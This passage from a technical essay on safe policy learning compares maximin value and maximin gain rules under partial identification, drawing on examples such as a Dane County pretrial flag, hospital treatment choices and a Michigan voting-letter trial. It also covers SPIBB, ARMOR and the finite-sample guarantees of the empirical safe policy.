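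If a flag counts as a loss of 1 and avoiding a violent offence as a gain of u, the current rule is worth 0.875u − 0.5 and flagging nobody is worth at least 0.775u, so flagging nobody has the higher worst-case value whenever u is below 5. An official who sets u at 4 would value the current rule at 3.0 and flagging nobody at 3.1 or more, and could correctly call dropping the flag safe. For a resident who sets u at 10, the same change could lower the value by 0.5. The two can therefore disagree about whether the change is safe even if they agree completely about the data and the possible models.

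The guarantee also applies to the population average. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out in their 2022 draft that a policy that is safe in this sense may still make some subgroups worse off.

When the policy class is restricted, the maximin rule can lead to a policy that might harm some subgroups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme treats people who score 4 or more, and that equal numbers of people score 2 and 3. In the worst case, treatment would raise the mean outcome by 0.04 at score 2 and lower it by 0.01 at score 3. A threshold policy can't treat people at score 2 without also treating those at score 3. Lowering the threshold to 2 has a positive worst-case gain overall, so it ranks above the present threshold under the maximin rule, even though people who score 3 might be harmed. Requiring a non-negative worst-case gain for every subgroup would prevent this, but it could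 also block changes that improve the overall average.

### Filling in the lowest possible outcomes

Analysts can often avoid searching through a set of models for each policy. They replace each outcome the data do not show with its lower bound, treat that bound as if it were known, and then find the best policy in the usual way. Ben-Michael and colleagues use this shortcut, which turns the two-step problem into a single maximisation.

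Let B(a,x) be the lowest value that m(a,x) takes over M. The worst-case value becomes

$$V^{\inf}(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_a \pi(X,a)\big\{u(a)\,[\tilde\pi(X,a)\,Y + (1-\tilde\pi(X,a))\,B(a,X)] + c(a)\big\}\Big]$$

This is the earlier formula for a policy's value, with B in place of the unknown m. The lower bound is the pessimistic choice because u(a) is not negative, so better outcomes never reduce utility.

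The solution is simpler if the decision-maker can choose a separate action for each group of cases. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* expresses it as choosing the action with the highest lower bound. The lower bound for the baseline action is the observed mean outcome. So the decision-maker changes a group's action only if the alternative's lower bound exceeds the group's current mean outcome, after allowing for any difference in cost.

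In the two-group example with the 0.05 limit, the analyst fills in 0.65 for treating group 1 and 0.45 for not treating group 2. Treatment then has the higher value in both groups, at 0.65 against 0.60 in group 1 and 0.70 against 0.45 in group 2. In the earlier simulation by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the same comparison lowers the treatment threshold from 10 to 4. This raises welfare by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for the oracle policy.

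The rule can also lead to withdrawing an action. In the earlier example with convictions and pending charges, 70% of the people the court acts on have a good outcome, but the additive assumption implies that 75% would have had one without action. If neither choice has a cost, the maximin policy is to stop acting on this group, a decision that depends entirely on the additive assumption. If the assumption holds and the four groups are of equal size, this would raise the overall share of good outcomes by 1.25 percentage points.

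Lei, Sahoo and Wager (2023), in *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection*, show that the maximin value rule compares the lower bound for treatment with the lower bound for no treatment. D'Adamo shows that the maximin gain rule sets a stricter test for treatment when the baseline is to treat nobody and the two outcomes can vary independently. It compares the lower bound for treatment with the upper bound for no treatment. When the data identify the untreated outcome exactly, its upper and lower bounds are equal, so the two comparisons are identical and the rules agree. Lei and colleagues study trials whose participants may not represent the people the policy is for. Both outcomes are then uncertain, and the two rules can disagree.

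A restricted policy class makes the last step harder because the decision-maker can't choose for each group separately. With the eight flag thresholds, calculating and comparing all eight worst-case values is still easy. Scoring rules with a whole-number weight on each risk factor are far too numerous to list, so Ben-Michael and colleagues use integer-programming software.

### When the shortcut is exact

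Replacing each unseen outcome with its lower bound gives a policy's exact worst-case value if a single model in M has all the unseen outcomes at their lower bounds together. That model is then the worst one for every policy, so the maximin policy is the best policy under it. D'Adamo proves that this substitution is exact for rectangular sets, and the no-interaction property makes it exact for Lipschitz limits too.

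The shortcut can fail when assumptions tie the unknowns together. Take the 0.15 limit again, and suppose the decision-maker also knows that treatment helps group 1 by at least 0.02 more than it helps group 2. Moving the treatment from group 2 to group 1 must then be an improvement, even though nobody knows how large either effect is. Half the population loses the smaller effect and half gains the larger one, so the average rises by at least 0.01:

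$$V(\text{group 1 only}) - V(\tilde\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{effect in group 1} - \text{effect in group 2}) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}(0.02) = 0.01$$

The exact worst-case value of treating only group 1 is therefore 0.66, so the maximin rule selects it. The extra assumption raises the separate lower bounds slightly, to 0.57 for treating group 1 and 0.47 for not treating group 2. The shortcut uses both bounds at once, which gives treating only group 1 a value of 0.52, well below the baseline's 0.65. No model in the set allows both means to be that low, because group 2's untreated mean must be 0.75 if group 1's treated mean is 0.57.

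An error of this kind makes the rule more cautious but not unsafe. A policy's filled-in value can be lower than its exact worst-case value but never higher, and the two are equal for the baseline. So a policy that beats the baseline on filled-in values also beats it on exact worst-case values. The enlarged set that Ben-Michael and colleagues use for linear models is therefore still safe.

Zhang and colleagues make a similar compromise for programmes that use different test-score cutoffs in different regions. A student just below one region's cutoff gets no aid, but students with the same score in another region may get it. Each region that gives aid at that score therefore provides a range for the missing outcome with aid, based on a limit on how quickly the difference between regions can change with the score. The sharp range is the overlap of these ranges, and its lower end gives the exact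 worst-case value.

The main method uses only one comparison region for each missing outcome, because estimating all the ranges together and taking the highest lower bound is statistically harder. This simpler method remains safe under the same assumptions but may miss some improvements. The policy it chose for a Colombian student-loan programme was rechecked using every available comparison region. The lower bound on the policy's value rose, and the conclusion about how it compared with the existing cutoffs stayed the same.

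## When the baseline's own value is uncertain

The proof that the maximin value rule never does worse than the baseline assumes the baseline has the same value under every model. This holds for the Dane County flag but often fails elsewhere. A hospital may want to compare a new rule with treating nobody, although its doctors have always treated some patients for reasons missing from the records. A health service may have a good trial of its current treatment, but in volunteers who differ from its usual patients. A company's strategy may lead customers into situations so rare that nobody knows what usually happens next. In these cases, the baseline's value V(π̃, m) changes with the model m, and the maximin value rule and the maximin gain rule can select different policies.

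### How the two rules come apart

Suppose the baseline leaves a single group of patients untreated. Between 50% and 70% of them would recover without treatment, and between 55% and 85% would recover with it. Neither action has a cost, and any untreated rate in its range can occur with any treated rate in its range.

| Policy | Worst-case value | Worst-case gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody (baseline) | 0.50 | 0 |
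| Treat everyone | 0.55 | 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.15 |

The maximin value rule treats everyone, because the lowest possible recovery rate is 55% with treatment and 50% without it. The maximin gain rule treats nobody, because treatment could lower the recovery rate by 15 percentage points. If the true rates are 70% without treatment and 55% with it, following the maximin value rule will make the group worse off.

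The earlier safety proof breaks at its first step. With m* as the true model, it now reads

$$V(\tilde\pi, m^*) \;\ge\; V^{\inf}(\tilde\pi) \;\le\; V^{\inf}(\pi^{\inf}) \;\le\; V(\pi^{\inf}, m^*)$$

The first sign in the chain was an equality when the baseline's value was known. Now the baseline's true value can be higher than its worst-case value, so the chain no longer shows that the maximin value policy does at least as well as the baseline. The policy is still guaranteed to achieve at least the baseline's worst-case value, which is 0.50 here. If the baseline is really worth 0.70, that guarantee allows the policy to do worse than the baseline.

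The maximin gain rule keeps its guarantee. Call its policy π^gain. If the baseline is in the policy class and m* is in the model set, then

$$V(\pi^{\text{gain}}, m^*) - V(\tilde\pi, m^*) \;\ge\; \min_m\{V(\pi^{\text{gain}}, m) - V(\tilde\pi, m)\} \;\ge\; 0$$

The first inequality holds because the gain under the true model can't be smaller than the worst-case gain. The second holds because the rule chooses the policy with the highest worst-case gain, and the baseline's gain over itself is zero under every model. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses this argument for decisions over many steps. The argument doesn't require knowing how the data were collected, so it applies even to a baseline that nobody has tried.

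### The rules for a single group

When the unknowns vary freely and the decision-maker can choose separately for each kind of case, both rules reduce to the comparisons of bounds described earlier. For cases of kind x, let L₁(x) and U₁(x) be the lowest and highest possible mean outcomes with treatment, and L₀(x) and U₀(x) the same without it. Let π(x) be the share of these cases that a policy treats. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* shows that the worst-case value is

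$$V^{\inf}(\pi) = E\big[\pi(X)\,L_1(X) + (1-\pi(X))\,L_0(X)\big]$$

Increasing π(x) shifts weight from L₀(x) to L₁(x), so the best policy treats when L₁(x) > L₀(x). The paper calls this the "max-min welfare" policy.

Its "max-min improvement" policy is the maximin gain rule with a baseline of treating nobody. It treats only when the lowest possible effect of treatment, L₁(x) − U₀(x), is positive.

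For any other baseline, the paper separates the cases in which the new policy adds treatment from those in which it takes treatment away. Write τ⁻(x) = L₁(x) − U₀(x) for the lowest possible effect, τ⁺(x) = U₁(x) − L₀(x) for the highest, and π̃(x) for the share the baseline treats. The worst-case gain is

$$E\big[\tau^-(X)\max\{\pi(X)-\tilde\pi(X),0\} - \tau^+(X)\max\{\tilde\pi(X)-\pi(X),0\}\big]$$

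The worst case assigns the lowest possible effect, τ⁻(x), to any treatment the policy adds to the baseline, and the highest, τ⁺(x), to any treatment it withdraws, since patients might lose that much. So the best policy treats everyone of kind x if τ⁻(x) is at least zero and nobody if τ⁺(x) is at most zero. If zero lies strictly between the two, the policy does whatever the baseline does, even if the baseline treats a random half of the group.

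In the example, the treatment effect could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.35, so the maximin gain rule keeps the baseline. If the hospital had been treating everyone, the same rule with the same ranges would have kept that policy, because stopping could worsen the outcome by up to 35 percentage points. The maximin value rule selects treatment in both cases because it does not depend on the baseline.

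D'Adamo draws the same distinction under the names "maximin welfare" and "maximin impact". A decision-maker using maximin welfare considers the worst-case outcome of each action, whereas one using maximin impact considers the worst-case difference between their outcomes. Maximin impact also needs less information. It requires only a range for the effect, which could come from a trial that reported only the difference between its two arms.

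### Current practice and a rule on paper

Unobserved confounding does not always make the baseline's value uncertain. Return to the 600 patients who look alike on paper, of whom 300 got the treatment and 200 of those recovered. Suppose that 150 of the 300 untreated patients recovered, and that hidden factors changed the odds of treatment by at most a factor of two (Λ = 2). The same calculation as before gives these recovery rates:

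| Option | Lowest recovery rate | Highest recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 50% | 75% |
| Treat nobody | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Leave the choice to doctors and patients, as now | 58.3% | 58.3% |

The last row has no range because it is the observed recovery rate, 350 of 600 patients. We know the value of current practice even though we can't write it as a rule based on the recorded characteristics, because the doctors used other information.

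If the hospital must treat either everyone or nobody, the maximin value rule selects treating everyone, because the worst-case recovery rate is 50%, against 37.5% for treating nobody. With treating nobody as the baseline, the maximin gain rule selects treating nobody, because treating everyone could lower recovery from 62.5% to 50%. If the hospital can also continue its current practice, that option has the highest worst-case value. With current practice as the baseline, both rules select it, as the equivalence requires.

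*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* formally adds this option under the name "self-selection". Its maximin value rule makes treatment compulsory only if treatment is sure to help, on average, people who are now untreated. In the example, compulsory treatment could result in 50 fewer recoveries among the 300 untreated patients, since as few as 100 of them might have recovered with treatment.

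Hess and colleagues write that the policy with the best worst-case value can also be defined as the one with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline. This is correct when the baseline is current practice, but not in general when it is a policy like treating nobody or treating at random. For example, the value of treating a random half of the 600 patients lies between 43.75% and 68.75%. Treating everyone has a higher worst-case value than this random policy, but it might do 6.25 points worse.

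### How much depends on the baseline

Lei and colleagues study cases like the health service's. They assume that a person's chance of entering the trial may depend in any way on the recorded characteristics. Hidden factors can raise or lower that chance by at most a factor of Γ. Randomisation identifies the true effect in the trial, τ(x), and each rule treats when τ(x) reaches a threshold. The thresholds come in a fixed order:

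$$H^-(x) \;\le\; H(x) \;\le\; H^+(x)$$

The maximin value rule uses H(x). The maximin gain rule uses H⁺(x) if the baseline does not treat cases of kind x, and H⁻(x) if it treats them.

The gap between the thresholds can be large. Suppose a trial tests a letter that encourages people to vote, and 30% of those who got no letter voted. With Γ = 1.5, voting and not voting could each be up to 1.5 times more or less common among the people the policy is for than in the trial, so their turnout without a letter could be anywhere from 20% to 45%. A campaign that sends no letters now would start only if turnout among the trial's letter recipients was above 63.3% (an effect of about +33 percentage points), since only then would the lowest possible turnout with a letter exceed 45%. A campaign that already sends letters would stop only if turnout among recipients was below 13.3% (an effect of about −17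 points). Under the maximin value rule, either campaign would send letters if turnout among recipients was above 30% (any positive effect).

Lei and colleagues tested their rules on a real trial of this kind from the 2006 Michigan primary. The letters listed the voting records of the recipient and the neighbours, with a warning that an updated list would follow. The researchers split the data into an artificial trial, where 67% of people had voted in 2004, and a target population, where 18% had. They hid the 2004 vote from the method.

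| Rule | Share sent a letter | Turnout in the target population |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the difference between populations | 66% | 31.1% |
| Maximin value (Γ = 1.5) | 100% | 33.8% |
| Maximin gain, baseline sends letters to all (Γ = 1.5) | 100% | 33.8% |
| Maximin gain, baseline sends none (Γ = 1.5) | 0% | 26.5% |

Two campaigns with the same data and the same Γ would therefore make opposite choices, and the one that started without letters would give up about 7 points of turnout.

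The rise from 66% to 100% in the maximin value result probably comes from the fitting procedure. The theorems assume continuous outcomes, but voting is a yes-or-no outcome. For such an outcome, the lower bound on turnout always rises with the turnout seen in the trial, so comparing lower bounds gives the same answer as comparing turnout in the trial. An exact maximin value rule would therefore have sent letters to the same people as the rule that ignores the difference between populations.

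A bad baseline can make the maximin gain rule perform very badly. In one of Lei and colleagues' simulations, a hidden trait makes treatment harmful for some people. The trait is present in 20% of trial participants and in half of one version of the target population, a difference within the limit Γ = 3. When the baseline was to treat nobody, the maximin gain and maximin value policies both had an average outcome of 0.82. When the baseline was to treat everyone, the maximin gain rule kept treating everyone and averaged −0.36, while a rule that ignored the difference between populations averaged about 0.66. The maximin gain rule's guarantee still held, because its policy did no worse than the baseline.

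D'Adamo objects to the maximin gain rule because the decision-maker has to specify a baseline and defend it. Treating nobody is not a neutral baseline, though it may look like one, because it turns the rule into maximin impact, which has a high threshold for treatment. I think the objection is serious when there is no established practice and weaker when there is one. For example, a hospital that already uses a rule has a natural baseline, and its patients have some claim not to be made worse off.

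*ARMOR* (Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2022) shows that the rule fails to improve many baselines. It can't improve a policy that is optimal under any one model in the set, however implausible that model is, because no other policy can beat it under that model. It also can't improve the maximin value policy or the minimax regret policy. If another policy beat the maximin value policy under every model, it would have a higher worst-case value, which contradicts the definition of maximin. The rule also can't improve the maximin gain policy for one baseline when run again with that policy as the new baseline.

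Xie and colleagues conclude that choosing the baseline means choosing the goal, and that the question of which rule performs better has no answer until someone says what the guarantee should cover. Using the best possible policy as the baseline does not avoid this choice. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that doing so gives a different criterion, because the best policy changes from model to model while a baseline stays fixed.

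### When both values rise and fall together

So far the treated and untreated outcomes have varied independently. Suppose instead that nobody knows how ill the patients in the single group are, but treatment always raises the recovery rate by 5 percentage points. The untreated rate is still between 50% and 70%, and the treated rate is now between 55% and 75%. The maximin gain rule treats everyone, because the gain is 0.05 under every model.

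A cautious analyst might apply a different test, and adopt the new policy only if its worst case is at least as good as the baseline's best case:

$$\min_{m} V(\pi, m) \;\ge\; \max_{m} V(\tilde\pi, m)$$

Treatment fails this test because 0.55 is less than 0.70. The test compares treating the patients if they are very ill with not treating them if they are healthier, although they are the same people in both cases. Even the baseline fails when compared with itself (0.50 against 0.70).

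Petrik and colleagues describe this as the standard test in earlier work on safe policies and give an example where it performs poorly. A decision-maker faces one situation that is well understood and another that is not. The baseline takes a poor action in the first and the best action in the second. A new policy corrects the mistake and otherwise matches the baseline.

| | Return if the uncertain situation turns out badly | Return if it turns out well |
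|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −10 | +10 |
| New policy | −9 | +11 |
| Gain | +1 | +1 |

The new policy gains 1 whatever happens, so the maximin gain rule adopts it. The test compares −9 with +10 and rejects the policy. With different numbers, the loss from using the test can be arbitrarily large.

When the unknowns vary freely and the policy replaces one action with another, the test and the maximin gain rule agree because both compare L₁ with U₀. They differ when the two actions' values are linked.

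### Decisions over many steps

Petrik and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, the standard model for sequential decisions. At each step the decision-maker is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. A policy's value, usually called its return, is its expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted.

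The model set contains every process whose transition probabilities are close enough to those estimated from the data. The permitted error for each state and action shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Much of this uncertainty is sampling error, but the uncertainty about actions the baseline never takes is an identification problem.

Uncertain transitions affect the baseline as well as its rivals. Petrik and colleagues show that the maximin gain rule may then need to randomise. In their example there are two possible models, and the choice comes down to two actions, here called A and B:

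| Policy | Return under model 1 | Return under model 2 | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Always A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A or B with equal chance | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A improves on the baseline only under model 1, and B only under model 2, but a coin toss between them has an expected gain of a half under both models. The maximin value rule chooses B, whose worst return is 2, so the rules disagree even though B never does worse than the baseline.

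Randomising works because no model makes both A and B useless. It would not help in the single-group example, where treating half the patients would only halve the possible loss of 0.15.

The maximin gain rule is also much harder to compute. An analyst can find a policy's worst-case value by choosing the worst transitions in each state separately, working backwards from later states. Finding its worst-case gain requires a single set of transitions that is bad for the new policy and good for the baseline. The analyst can't choose these separately for each state, because both policies may pass through the same state and then act differently, so a transition that hurts one may hurt the other more.

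Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Even finding the worst-case gain of one given policy is NP-hard.

The difficulty disappears if the transitions that follow the baseline's own actions are known exactly. The baseline's return is then the same under every model, so the earlier equivalence between the maximin gain rule and the maximin value rule also holds in this multi-step setting, and fast methods exist.

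Petrik and colleagues turn this result into a practical approximation. They treat the transitions for the baseline's actions as free of error, keep the error for all other actions, and solve the easier problem. They argue that the data often come from running the baseline, which makes those transitions the best known, and that an error in them often changes both policies' returns by similar amounts. But the reduced set of models may exclude the true one, so the guarantee for the exact rule does not carry over to the approximation.

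The approximation was tested on two simulated problems. In one, a grid represented customers' interactions with a website, and the baseline policy ignored customer satisfaction. With few samples, the approximation improved on the baseline considerably more than the other methods did. Treating the estimated model as exact sometimes produced a policy much worse than the baseline.

The other problem was buying and selling energy with a battery. The physics of the battery was known but the movement of prices was not, and the baseline used only three price levels while the simulation had ten. The approximation did best in most cases. The grid results are averages over 40 runs and the battery results over only 5, so the battery results are weaker evidence.

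The baseline's value is also known if the comparison is with one recorded history. In *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Lally, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) look for the treatments that would have given each simulated sepsis patient the best worst-case return, when the records do not show who has diabetes. The recorded return is a fixed number, so the same policy also maximises the worst-case improvement over it. On average, for ten patients without diabetes, the estimated worst-case return was 0.5 below the recorded return, but the chosen policies' actual return was 5.0 above it. Results varied widely between patients.

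### Later work on safe policy improvement

Because the exact problem is so hard, later researchers mostly changed it. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) describes the most influential alternative, "safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping" (SPIBB), which Romain Laroche and others had introduced earlier. The analyst sets a minimum count, such as 50 observations. If an action appears in the data fewer times than that in a given state, the new policy must use it there exactly as often as the baseline does. Everywhere else, the new policy does whatever looks best in the estimated model.

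SPIBB's guarantee is weaker than that of the exact maximin gain rule. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the new policy's return is at most ζ below the baseline's. Part of ζ covers estimation error and shrinks with the square root of the minimum count, so raising the count from 25 to 100 halves that part. But a higher count also makes the policy copy the baseline more often. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends the approach, notes that because of ζ the new policy is not guaranteed to improve on the baseline.

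SPIBB behaves much like the baseline-preserving rule for a single group, except that it uses counts instead of bounds. In the Dane County flag problem, the court has never left a 5-point arrestee unflagged, so the count for that action is zero and SPIBB would always keep the flag. The maximin rules can recommend a change there because they use the analyst's assumptions about how outcomes vary between scores.

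Simão and colleagues consider the case where the baseline policy is not known exactly. For example, medical records show what doctors did but not the rule they followed. They replace the baseline with the observed frequency of each action in each state, and prove that the guarantee against the true baseline still holds with a larger allowance. The added allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded histories, so four times as many histories halve it. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) instead uses known structure in the transition probabilities to try to get more out of limited data.

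Bhardwaj and colleagues returned to the maximin gain rule. Most earlier guarantees applied only to the policy that collected the data, which is often the wrong comparison. For instance, a robot's records may come from a different task. Their method, ARMOR, accepts any baseline whose action the analyst can query in each state.

One example has five cells in a row. The decision-maker starts in the middle and earns 0.1 at the left end or 1.0 at the right end. All the data come from a policy that always goes left, while the baseline always goes right, and nobody knows in advance that the baseline is better. Ordinary pessimistic methods go left, since only that reward appears in the data. The maximin gain rule goes right and earns 1.0, because going left falls far short of the baseline in any model where the right end has a high reward, and the only way to avoid that loss is to copy the baseline.

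For larger problems, ARMOR trains two neural-network components against each other. One adjusts the model, within what the data allow, to make the new policy look as bad as possible relative to the baseline, and the other adjusts the policy in response. This training solves the problem only approximately, so the proof covers the exact rule but not the trained system. In the researchers' tests on standard benchmarks, ARMOR was competitive with leading methods and improved on the baseline across a wide range of pessimism settings.

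## Estimating the rule from a finite sample

The maximin rule uses observed means. In the two-group example, 60% of untreated people in group 1 and 70% of treated people in group 2 have a good outcome. The example takes these figures as exact, but in practice an analyst estimates them from a sample, and sampling error alone can make the rule depart from the baseline.

### How noise moves the rule off the baseline

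The two groups' treated means can differ by at most 0.15. With exact means, the lowest possible treated mean in group 1 is therefore 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. Group 1's untreated mean is higher, at 0.60, so the rule keeps the baseline.

Suppose the analyst has 100 people from each group and puts the sample means into the same formula. The estimated rule treats both groups whenever group 2's sample mean exceeds group 1's by more than 0.15. The true difference is 0.10 and its estimate has a standard error of about 0.067, so this happens in about 23% of samples. If group 1's true treated mean is 0.55, switching to treating both groups lowers the value from 0.65 to 0.625, even though the 0.15 limit is correct.

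The rule picks the policy with the highest estimated worst-case value, which tends to be one whose estimate is too high. Adding candidate policies makes this problem worse because each is another chance for such an error. Ben-Michael and colleagues add that the danger is greatest when the estimated means approach the true ones slowly as the sample grows, which is common with flexible models.

### The empirical safe policy

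Their remedy is to enlarge the model set until it covers the sampling error, and then apply the maximin rule as before.

The analyst begins with a confidence interval for the mean outcome of each kind of case under the baseline. Together the intervals must form a uniform band, meaning that with probability at least 1 − α they all contain their true means at once:

$$P\big(\tilde m(x) \in \hat C_\alpha(x) \text{ for every } x\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

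Here m̃(x) is the true mean and Ĉ_α(x) is the interval. With only a few kinds of case, it is enough to use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error α equally among the intervals. The Dane County flag has seven possible point totals and Ben-Michael and colleagues set α at 0.2, so each interval may miss the true mean with probability 0.2/7, or about 2.9%.

The original model set M contained only models that matched the observed means exactly. The enlarged set contains every admissible model that stays inside the band:

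$$\hat M_n(\alpha) = \{f \in F : f(\tilde\pi(x),x) \in \hat C_\alpha(x) \text{ for every } x\}$$

If the band contains all the true means, every model in M is also in the enlarged set, so the enlarged set contains M with probability at least 1 − α. The last step is maximin over this set:

$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\min_{m\in\hat M_n(\alpha)}\{\hat V(\pi,m)-\hat V(\tilde\pi)\}$$

V̂ is the sample version of the value, and the resulting π̂ is the empirical safe policy. Setting α = 1 shrinks the band to the point estimates and brings back the original problem.

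In the two-group sample, α = 0.2 gives a 90% interval for each group. Group 2's interval is about 0.70 ± 0.075, so the lowest possible treated mean in group 1 falls from 0.55 to about 0.475. The table uses a normal approximation to show the share of samples in which each version of the rule treats both groups.

| Limit on treated means | People per group | Point estimates | 80% band |
|---|---|---|---|
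| 0.15 (exact rule keeps the baseline) | 100 | 23% | 4% |
| 0.15 | 1,000 | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 (exact rule treats both groups) | 100 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 99% | 89% |

The band removes most of the unjustified switches, but it also blocks some justified ones. When the 0.05 limit holds, treating both groups is a sure gain, and with 100 people per group the rule with the band chooses it about half as often as the rule without it.

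A trial of the existing rule can reduce the uncertainty in another way. The Dane County experimenters randomised whether the judge saw the assessment, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could work with the effect of showing it, τ(a,x), instead of the outcome itself. If u is the same for every action, a policy's value is

$$V(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_a \pi(X,a)\{u\,\tau(a,X)+c(a)\}\Big] + u\,E[m(\text{no sheet},X)]$$

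The last term is the same for every policy, so the analyst only has to restrict how the effects vary between arrestees. Effects often vary less than outcomes, which makes a tight restriction easier to believe.

### What the sample guarantees

Ben-Michael and colleagues prove two theorems about the empirical safe policy. The first, "statistical safety", assumes that the baseline is in the policy class and the true outcome model is in M. For any δ up to 1/e (about 0.37), with probability at least 1 − α − δ,

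$$V(\tilde\pi)-V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 6C(K-1)\Big[\max_a R_n(\Pi_a) + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\log\tfrac{K-1}{\delta}}\Big]$$

The new policy is worse than the baseline by at most an amount that depends on the complexity of the policy class and the size of the sample. K is the number of actions, C is the largest absolute utility and n is the number of cases. The probability α allows for samples in which the band misses a true mean, and δ allows for samples that misrepresent the population in other ways.

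R_n is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of policies can fit pure noise. Give every case a label of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and let ε_i be the label of case i. Then find the member of the class that lines up best with the labels, and average the result over many rounds of tossing and many samples:

$$R_n(\Pi_a) = E\Big[\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\Big|\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\varepsilon_i\,\pi(X_i,a)\Big|\Big]$$

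If every case is different and the class contains every possible policy, some policy assigns the action to exactly the cases labelled +1, so the complexity is at least a half however large the sample. The eight flag thresholds can barely fit the coin tosses. With 1,891 cases, the number in the Dane County data, their complexity is below 0.06 by a standard inequality. The theorem is therefore informative about simple policy classes but not very informative about unrestricted ones.

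Errors in the estimated means do not appear in the bound, because the band already allows for them. But if the means are badly estimated, the band is wide and the rule falls back on the baseline.

The allowance is too large to use as a practical margin. With two actions, 1,891 cases, a utility scale with C = 10 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term alone contributes about 4.8, when the whole difference between a good and a bad outcome is 10. Getting that term down to 0.1 would take more than four million cases. The theorem is better read as describing how fast the possible loss shrinks as the sample grows, which for a fixed simple class is roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

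The second theorem concerns the "optimality gap", the amount by which the empirical safe policy falls short of the oracle policy π*. It also assumes that u is positive and the same for all actions. With probability at least 1 − α − δ,

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2C\,\hat W\big(\pi^*(1-\tilde\pi)\big) + 6C(K-1)\Big[\max_a R_n(\Pi_a) + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\log\tfrac{K-1}{\delta}}\Big]$$

The new term, Ŵ, is the width of the enlarged model set where the oracle and the baseline choose different actions. It equals the average outcome of the oracle's action under the most favourable model in the set minus the same average under the least favourable. Both averages include all cases, but count the outcome as zero where the two policies agree.

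Suppose treating both groups is really best in the two-group example. The oracle then differs from the baseline only in group 1, where the 0.15 limit allows a treated mean between 0.55 and 0.85. Group 1 is half the population, so the width is 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15. With 100 people per group and the 80% band, the width rises to about 0.225. More data would reduce it to 0.15 but no further, because the remaining width comes from partial identification. The width is zero if the baseline is the oracle policy.

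This bound is also loose. In the example, it allows a gap of 0.30 even with exact means, whereas keeping the baseline forgoes at most 0.125.

### Safety against missed improvements

A lower α widens the model set, which makes a harmful switch less likely but also makes the rule miss more improvements. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare this to hypothesis testing, where a stricter test makes fewer false discoveries but has less power to detect real effects. Keeping the baseline corresponds to the null hypothesis. In the table above, moving from point estimates to the 80% band cut unjustified switches from 23% to 4% and justified ones from 77% to 36%.

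Choosing the class F involves the same trade-off, except that the analyst can calculate how often a confidence band will miss but not how often a Lipschitz cap will be wrong.

Nobody knows the oracle policy in advance, so the width in the second theorem is not something an analyst can compute. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead take the largest width over all the policies under consideration:

$$\hat S = \sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\hat W\big(\pi(1-\tilde\pi)\big)$$

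They call this the "size" of the model set and use it as a diagnostic. The size depends on both the policy class and the data. In the two-group example with exact means, the policy that departs furthest from the baseline treats group 1 instead of group 2. This policy depends on two unknown means, each with a range of 0.30, so the size is 0.30. If the only alternative to the baseline is treating both groups, the size is 0.15.

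Plotting the size against the confidence level separates the two kinds of uncertainty. At a confidence level of zero, the band is just the point estimates, so any remaining size comes from identification. The increase at higher confidence levels comes from sampling error. In the Dane County analysis, the size was near its maximum for two of the three risk scores, which suggests that the data held little information about changing them. A large size is only a warning, because the oracle policy may be close to the baseline, in which case there was little to gain anyway.

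### Worst-case weights under confounding

All of this applies to a baseline policy that gives similar cases the same action. Where similar cases received different actions, an analyst can use the probability of each action as well as a model of the outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues say their own method is unsuitable in that setting. The remaining difficulty is that hidden factors may have influenced which cases got which action.

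Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, approached this through the weights. Ordinary inverse-probability weighting gives each case the weight w̃, equal to 1 divided by the recorded probability of the action it received. Since w̃ − 1 is the odds of not receiving that action, the marginal sensitivity model's limit Λ on the odds translates directly into limits on the true weight:

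$$1+\tfrac{1}{\Lambda}(\tilde w_i-1)\;\le\; W_i \;\le\; 1+\Lambda(\tilde w_i-1)$$

A patient with a recorded one-in-two chance of treatment has w̃ = 2. With Λ = 2, the true weight could be anything from 1.5 to 3.

For each candidate policy, Kallus and Zhou look for the permitted weights that make it compare worst with the baseline. They treat outcomes as losses. With higher outcomes better, and A_i standing for the action that case i received, the estimated gain is

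$$\hat G(\pi;W)=\sum_a \frac{\sum_{i:A_i=a}W_i\{\pi(X_i,a)-\tilde\pi(X_i,a)\}Y_i}{\sum_{i:A_i=a}W_i}$$

For each policy, the rule finds the weights that minimise this estimate, then picks the policy whose minimum is highest. With two actions, the method finds these weights by first sorting the cases by their contribution to the comparison. It then gives cases on one side of a cut-off their largest weight and those on the other side their smallest, and searches for the cut-off that makes the estimate lowest.

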